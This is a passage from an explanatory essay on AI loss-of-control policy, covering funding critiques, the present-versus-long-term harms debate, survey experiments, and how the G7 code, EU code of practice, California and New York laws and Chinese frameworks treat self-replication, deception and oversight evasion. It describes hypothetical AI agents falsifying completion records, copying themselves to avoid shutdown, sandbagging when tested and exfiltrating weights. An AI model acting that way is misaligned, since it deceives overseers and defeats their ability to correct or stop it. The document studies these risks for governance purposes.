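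The argument about interests is more convincing for statements than for laws. The company heads gave up nothing by signing one sentence about extinction, but they would have given up a great deal under the six-month pause. Compulsory testing would fall in between, because large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Some participants in the British preparatory events warned of such regulatory capture, in which rules protect the firms they were meant to restrain. Lawmakers who share this suspicion can still act on the danger by preferring measures that would be expensive for the biggest companies.

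### The network and its money

Critics also charge that a small, well-funded network put loss of control on the agenda. The early history partly supports them, since people from one small circle wrote the warnings that reached policymakers in 2015. Campos and Schiff trace the later funding in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where donations do the most good. By 2023 the foundation had given $330 million for work on extreme risks from AI. The grants paid for fellowships, conferences, university research and new organisations, in a field that had no degree courses or established careers.

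The network also helped build the industry it warned about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that people in the network still argue about this grant. Some believe it sped up dangerous research, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety.

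Müller and Spielkamp trace the influence into the US Senate, where a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the network had access to an important office, but not that Katz changed what Heinrich or the Senate did.

Researchers have studied how the network affects ideas. Tech Policy Press reported on a special journal issue whose editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish about the industry. Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, spoke to the outlet about research in the issue on how the AI safety community forms and spreads its beliefs. Such research can explain why an idea spread, but it can't establish whether the idea is false, because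 donors can also fund the spread of true ideas.

People who want less regulation have made the same charge. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that Open Philanthropy had financed a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll, reported by Fortune (2025), in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll does not separate fear of superintelligence from other reasons Americans may distrust AI, such as fear for their jobs or dislike of technology companies. Two months earlier, Müller and Spielkamp had written that the ideas of the network, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, suited the Trump administration's political activity.

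The network's money did not push present harms out of official documents either. Campos and Schiff find that researchers who study bias, transparency and accountability have been unusually successful for a new field, and that government papers on AI very commonly include large sections on ethics. Donors have supported this work too. Harris announced that ten foundations had promised an initial $200 million for causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. That is more than half of what Open Philanthropy had given to work on extreme risks over about seven years, although the $200 million was a promise and Open Philanthropy's grants had already been paid.

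### The case for acting in advance

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, defends the principle behind the 2015 insurance argument, that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be bad enough.

The principle matters most when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. If a bank's software discriminates against 1,000 borrowers, a regulator can study their cases, order compensation and make the bank change the program. This doesn't undo all the harm to those borrowers, but it better protects later ones. Societies have made many technologies safer in this way. The method fails for strict loss of control because people might be unable to recover from the first case. A government that waits until the harm is as well documented as discrimination in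 lending will act too late.

Müller and Spielkamp object to the calculations that often accompany this argument. Suppose a present harm is certain to ruin the lives of 10 million people, and a philosopher estimates that a new AI system has a 0.001% chance of preventing the existence of a million billion future people. The expected loss is 10 billion people, or 1,000 times the present harm. Even if the probability is 100 times smaller, the expected loss is still ten times the present harm. Any present harm would count for less in such a comparison. The probability also comes from expert opinion, not from counting past cases. Müller and Spielkamp further argue that the arithmetic cannot account for human rights, which people do not lose just because someone else would gain more.

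This objection is strong against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and huge imagined populations, but the case for preparing early doesn't depend on either. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could still consider that worth preventing. The dispute is then about whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

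Those who want governments to prepare early also argue that the same tools address both present harms and loss of control. Harris announced a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in American hospitals. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to reduce the number of overdue scans, and the agent marks them as completed when they haven't been done. A report of the incident would help the hospital find the patients who missed their scans. It would also give researchers a real case of a badly chosen goal and of an agent whose records hide the problem.

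Liability is better suited to present harms than to loss of control. A company that expects to pay for wrong medical decisions has a reason to test its software first, and the threat of a lawsuit grows with the number of patients. But a company worth $50 billion cannot pay damages of $500 billion, so once damages exceed what the company is worth, a larger disaster costs its owners nothing more. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no working court to hear the case. Governments would therefore need to act before the harm as well, for example by requiring tests or insurance.

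Testing can in principle address both present harms and loss of control, but testers have to divide their time between the two because they learn little about one from a good test of the other. A government institute with 100 days to examine a model can spend 60 of them on whether it gives worse medical advice to women and 40 on whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, or the other way round.

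### Taking "near-term" and "long-term" apart

Some researchers had tried to end the quarrel before Bletchley made it public. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division into two camps a mistake and urged researchers to pay more attention to the connections between them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the labels themselves. They found that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean at least four different things:

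- Capabilities: whether the harm comes from existing AI or from much more advanced systems.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come soon or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the harm well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether research covers harms of every size or concentrates on the largest.

All four are matters of degree. The table applies them to a harm from the open letter and a standard example of loss of control.

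| | A loan program marks down applicants from poor postcodes | An AI agent copies itself to rented servers to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Simple software is enough | Needs far more than the AI of 2020 could do |
| Impacts | Starts at once; the applicants' children may still be poorer in 40 years | Could follow within days of the escape |
| Certainty | High; auditors can check past decisions | Low, especially about how far the agent would get |
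| Extremity | Moderate for each family, large across a country | Anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe |

A harm described as near-term may have longer-lasting effects than one described as long-term, which could do most of its damage in a week. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers were neglecting cases in which existing AI has consequences decades later. An unfair algorithm might make inequality very hard to reverse, for instance, or surveillance might slowly change what people expect to keep private.

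The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody has made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom with a survey showing that experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Stuart Russell and a co-author pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed mainly about whether work on the problem was already important and useful. Another AI researcher, Andrew Ng, directly questioned the value of such early work when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

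Prunkl and Whittlestone do not claim that clearer terms would produce agreement. People who think society owes most to its worst-off members will probably put the loan program first. Others will accept great uncertainty to prevent the largest harms. But rapid progress in AI since 2020 has brought the two examples closer on capabilities, so a critic who objects that the second is too distant now has to argue more from how uncertain it is.

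The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh joins the two concerns differently in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh calls the usual scenario, in which a very powerful system causes an abrupt catastrophe, "decisive". In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos are so common that public debate hardly works, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve. After an attack on the grid, people who no longer trust official announcements may ignore instructions to save power, and a government short of tax revenue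 may be unable to repair the damage.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing AI may worsen other dangers to humanity. If either account is right, reducing disinformation or unemployment also reduces existential risk, and the two camps are partly working on the same problem. But Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment that does not show how likely a collapse is, and she leaves open how much damage a society can absorb before it reaches the critical point. Societies have also recovered from wars and depressions that did several kinds of harm at once.

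Her scenario differs from gradual loss of control because society could collapse even if people could still switch off every system involved. It also gives a new reason to address present harms, but one that the victims may not want. The signatories of the open letter thought it wrong for an algorithm to dismiss someone unfairly, whether or not this brought civilisation closer to collapse.

*Bridging the gap* proposes a more modest solution borrowed from law, the "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Similarly, a trade union and a researcher who fears superintelligence could both support a law on incident reporting. They would find it harder to agree on how to divide the reporting agency's staff between their concerns.

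### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

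Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, one read five about its immediate risks, one read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

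The table shows the difference in average rating between people who read the existential headlines and people who read nothing. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without an adjustment, three or four would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
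|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

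The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about existential harm. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they increased it. Only the second experiment suggested distraction, with a fall of 0.42 points that narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse should not be a choice between the two.

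These experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, and years of alarming coverage could have a different effect. More importantly, participants could give both kinds of harm high ratings, but a minister with £10 million for AI research can spend more on one subject only by spending less on another. The Bletchley organisers likewise had two days and about 100 places, so they could add a session or a guest only by leaving out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

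To settle whether concern about loss of control distracts from present harms, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and meeting time before and after 2023, and estimate what governments would have done without the warnings about loss of control. A ministry that doubled its spending on loss of control might have taken the money from work on bias, or it might have received new money that nobody would have offered for that work.

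Experts do not divide neatly into two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists could each choose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities received 21.6%. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%, so even the leading area was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

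Campaigners who fear extinction may also have practical reasons to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the scenario. Based on tests of messages with 1,063 people, it recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

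### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the view of AI that makes it seem necessary to choose between addressing present harms and preventing loss of control. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and trained their workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays between advances in AI research and their economic effects, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

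Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because a system with a bad goal would need a great deal of power to cause a catastrophe. They doubt that people would give this power to a system that had not proved reliable in less important work. For example, a telephone company would probably withdraw an agent that deletes complaints long before it was given control of a power grid. They would rely on familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions, and they also want societies to become better at absorbing failures. In their view, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security.

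Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for faults that people can see. It is weaker for an agent that can predict its supervisors' reactions, because such an agent might build up an excellent record by hiding its mistakes. They treat such deception as an important engineering problem that developers should address during training and after release.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. They also thought people were already relying on chatbots at work faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Users now let agents send email and make purchases, which supports this second point, although a wrong purchase does far less damage than a power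 grid failure.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with members of the AI Futures Project. They accepted that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Both sides agreed that alignment remained unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should support transparency, audits and reporting. They still disagreed about how soon such AI might arrive, and so about how much governments should sacrifice to prepare for it.

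## Loss of control in commitments, codes and laws, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2026, officials in the G7, the United States, the EU and China began to name particular failure modes. A government has to specify what companies should look for before it can require audits or incident reports, and the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "issues of control" is too vague for this. Engineers can test for specific behaviors, such as a model copying itself to another computer or switching off a monitoring tool.

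### The G7 code and the American order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In it, they asked developers to consider the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

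Both behaviours can defeat an off switch. A company that finds a fault in its model can shut the model down on its own servers, but it can't shut down a copy on a rented server it doesn't know about. A model that trains another model may pass on its faults, including a badly chosen goal, and the developers may have tested only the original.

The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no numerical threshold. Developers who adopt it commit to "devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", which a company could do with little effort. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* took the clause on self-replication as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. The clause is weak evidence for that interpretation, since the G7 leaders gave no opinion on how likely self-replication was or how much harm it would do.

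The code is still voluntary. In April 2025 organisations began publishing reports on how they apply it. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school among the first to report.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on the same day as the G7 agreement. It covered models that could pose serious risks to security. Its three examples were models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or make possible "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what they do. Paul Scharre, commenting for CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, called all three abilities "somewhat speculative" but thought existing models already showed early signs of them.

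The order's reporting rules initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), more than any company was known to have used. Companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy), and the results of safety tests, including tests for self-replication. The order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Reporting was a reasonable duty for a speculative risk, because it would burden companies little if the abilities never appeared and would give the government warning if they did.

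The order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. In June 2026 he signed a new order, under which the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" and developers may submit them for testing. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the submissions as voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licences or advance approval.

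### The Seoul summit of May 2024

Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed on more precise wording at the second AI summit, the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval.

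Testers measure a model's capability to replicate by telling it to copy itself and recording how far it gets. To measure its propensity to replicate, they have to give it a different task and see whether it copies itself without being asked.

The ministers did not treat the danger as proven, and called for more empirical data on highly capable agents. They did not say what level of capability would be too high, but planned to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, but the Paris summit's declaration of February 2025 contained none. The Seoul statement has no legal force. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk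 thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, joined 15 others in a separate set of promises, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework explaining when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025.

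This is a stronger promise than anything in the ministers' statement, but the companies set their own thresholds. One might stop when a model copies itself in one attempt out of ten, and another only at nine out of ten, and both would have kept the promise. The companies also decided how much to write about loss of control. The British press release gave only one example of what they might measure, which was misuse by "bad actors".

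### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the preamble, legislators repeated the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and copied the G7's clause on self-replication almost word for word. The preamble creates no duties, but Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

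Article 55 does not explain how a company should do all this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

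Under this definition, people can lose control of a model before it has hurt anyone. The drafters list several possible causes, including misalignment, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. Another is "self-reasoning", which covers a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it.

For each of the four risks, a company has to describe how things could go wrong and set measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For self-replication, a model might reach the first tier if it can carry out single steps, such as renting a server, the second if it can copy itself from start to finish in a test, and the third if it can also keep the copy running while people are looking for it. A new model that completes nine of the ten steps has not reached the second tier, but the code also requires a safety margin, because testers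 may have failed to bring out the model's best performance, or users may give it better tools after release. A careful company would therefore apply the second tier's protections.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached, so that it can prepare safeguards in time. By the release date, it must normally send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

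The drafters also considered that a model might act against its own developer, and they count AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a company's security, together with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. If a model's weights leave secure storage, whether a thief or the model itself moved them, the company has five days to send a first report after learning of its model's involvement. It has two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

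Companies still choose their own tiers, as they did after Seoul, but the AI Office can now question the choice. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, order a recall or impose a fine of up to 3% of global annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with companies since 2025. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) mentions "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that had recently drawn public attention.

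The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers loss of control. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The AI Office may not have enough people to check the companies' reasoning. Soares reports that 38 of its 145 staff work in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within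 a few years. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Unless the threshold changes, the new staff could have to spend much of their time on models that are no longer among the most capable.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. California's legislators started from the damage a model might contribute to, rather than from people's ability to direct it, as the European drafters had. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier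 developer or user".

The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Their frameworks must address the risk of an internally used model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is a sensible precaution, because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it.

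Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One such incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Another is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The legislators did not define "loss of control". If an AI agent running a warehouse injures a worker because a network fault kept the staff from stopping it, a court might have to decide whether the company had to report it.

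The European and Californian rules can treat the same event differently. If a model copies its weights to an outside server, and engineers find and delete the copy an hour later, a company that follows the EU code has to report the event within five days. In California, stolen or escaped weights and loss of control must be reported under their own clauses only if someone dies or is injured. The company would therefore have to report the copying only if it met the conditions of the clause on deception. California could miss some of the most informative incidents because nobody was hurt.

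Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. Developers must publish their approach to reducing risk and follow it, so a company can comply by promising little, although journalists and competitors can see what it has promised. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

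New York's legislature passed broader wording in June 2025. This earlier version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event suggested a danger of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The National Law Review also lists the "escape of model weights" as a reportable incident. This wording would probably have covered the model that copied itself for an hour.

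Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's published text uses California's phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and counts loss of control as an incident only where it causes death or injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the computing power and revenue thresholds are the same as California's.

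New York's RAISE Act will still require faster incident reports than California's law. The deadline is 72 hours, and negotiators dropped compulsory outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. For incidents that put people in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours, as in California (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (BillTrack50). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

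Both states set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but better algorithms may soon let developers train models below it that are as capable as those above it. Neither law would cover these models, even if they were dangerous. Better algorithms would also have weakened a limit on computing power under the 2023 pause proposal.

### What "out of control" means in Chinese documents

China's President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", repeating a demand from the 2021 ethical norms. It also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk. The initiative is a diplomatic statement with no thresholds or legal force, and it does not explain how people might lose control.

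China's national committee for cybersecurity standards warned in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". Apart from the mention of self-awareness, the warning is close to Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals, and it describes active loss of control as clearly as any European or American text.

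Self-awareness is harder to turn into a rule because no accepted test can detect it. The EU code uses a similar-sounding term, "self-reasoning", which is more practical because researchers can measure how often a model correctly guesses that it is being evaluated.

The committee published a second version in September 2025. It kept the warning about AI escaping human control and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. But it used the same Chinese word, *shikong*, for losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that passage, the danger is that an AI system could give extremists information that governments have tried to restrict. This is misuse, because the system is obeying its user, and the EU code covers it under weapons.

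"Controllable" (*kekong*) is even broader. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented in Shanghai in July 2025, includes safety and controllability among its principles and calls for risk testing and different rules for different levels of risk. The word can describe a system that people can switch off, one that behaves predictably, or one that does not depend on foreign suppliers. "Out of control" in Chinese documents therefore matches the European and American meaning where the subject is a system that replicates or seeks power. Someone who only counted these words would overestimate the attention Chinese officials pay to that danger.

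The two frameworks are guidance for companies and writers of technical standards. They set no limit on computing power and carry no fines, although the second version proposes grading AI systems by use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment. Binding Chinese rules deal more with present harms. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services have had to prevent discrimination, protect personal data and keep out content the state forbids. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, adds a general state commitment to improve AI ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but does not specifically require companies to test whether a model can evade human control.

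### The failure modes compared

The table shows which failure modes each text names in connection with control. The California and New York laws share a row because their wording is nearly identical.

| Text | Evading oversight or control | Deceiving overseers | Copying itself | Training or creating other AI | Seeking power | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Voluntary |
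| US executive order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Revoked |
| Seoul statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Political commitment |
| Chinese framework, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Guidance; second version in 2025 |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Binding in California; from January 2027 in New York |

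The EU code has the longest list of failure modes. It accompanies a legal duty, but companies may prove compliance in another way. The American laws name fewer failure modes, partly because their main test is the size of the harm. A model that kills 60 people while evading its developer's control would fall under SB 53 whether or not it had copied itself first.

All five failure modes are model behaviours, so they belong to active loss of control. The European definition could in principle also cover a ministry that no longer dares to switch off its benefits system, because people would have lost the ability to shut it down reliably. But the drafters' list of causes concerns model behaviour, and a company that followed it would have little reason to ask how dependent its customers had become.

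### Where the texts put present harms

The G7 leaders' code puts all its risks in one list, where self-replication comes immediately before bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy, followed by disinformation. The Chinese committee also used a single list in 2024, and grouped AI that seizes control with discrimination under ethical risks. A single list avoids ranking the harms, which the critics at Bletchley would have welcomed, but it also allows a company to work on whichever item is easiest and report that it has followed the code.

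Biden's order dealt with both kinds of danger in different sections. The White House wrote that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and other parts addressed privacy and lost jobs, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarises. The duty to report test results applied only to the largest models, those above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It made sense to treat the dangers separately, because even a very small program can discriminate against job applicants, and that threshold would have missed almost all such programs.

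The EU's code has two tiers of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four listed risks, including loss of control, but identify other risks case by case. Samwald and colleagues mention discrimination, privacy and the environment as examples to consider. A company must treat one of these as a systemic risk only if, among other conditions, it is specific to the most advanced models, which ordinary bias usually is not.

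Other European rules cover ordinary bias, including the parts of the AI Act on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these parts from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The proposal left enforcement against general-purpose models unchanged, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The critics at Bletchley could fairly object to a timetable that puts a hypothetical danger ahead of unfair hiring software, though the timing does not show that work on loss of control caused the delay. Some protections for individuals also became enforceable in August 2026, including bans on systems that exploit vulnerable people or score them unfairly.

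American states address catastrophic risk and other AI harms in separate laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with rules on "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers rather than catastrophic risk, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Separate laws let legislators choose a suitable threshold for each problem, but they are less effective against harms that fall between the categories, such as when an office slowly stops checking its software.

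### Whether anyone can test for loss of control

A car maker can improve its crash tests by comparing them with real crashes. No severe loss of control has happened, so nobody can check in the same way whether a test predicts one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, as Andrew Critch's advice to the White House in 2016 implied. If both points hold, a company could spend millions on tests, send the AI Office a long report and still know little about the danger.

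Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet allow "a complete assessment", so a company cannot skip an assessment because the evidence is limited. They allow estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", where numbers would suggest too much precision. For most systemic risks, a company may use other criteria if measurable tiers are unsuitable, but it must use measurable tiers for loss of control and the other three listed risks.

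Because a model might behave well only during tests, the code requires measures that make it harder for the model to hide what it can do. The code's definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies have to use the best available methods to prevent this, such as giving the model more computing time and better tools, or training it further on the task. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to a version with few safety restrictions and to the written reasoning the model produces before it answers. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests, and normally requires outside evaluators as well as the company's own.

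This works fairly well for capabilities. If a model cannot rent a server even when skilled testers train it to and help it at every step, it is unlikely to do so alone soon after. It is harder when a model passes, because the company then has to argue that the model will not copy itself unasked, or that its safeguards would stop it, and the evidence for either claim is weaker.

Suppose testers give such a model 3,000 ordinary tasks and it never tries to copy itself. If the tests resemble real use, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000. But if customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 10,000 attempts a day. To lower the limit to one attempt a day, the testers would need to run about 30 million tasks without an attempt.

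The code also requires companies to monitor their models after release. On 17 July 2026 the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information from real use could supplement earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Monitoring can reveal an attempt to evade control that no test provoked, but it protects people only if the attempt fails or people can still reverse its effects. A company therefore also needs safeguards that are effective against the model, and its safety margin has to allow for the possibility that those safeguards will be bypassed or disabled.

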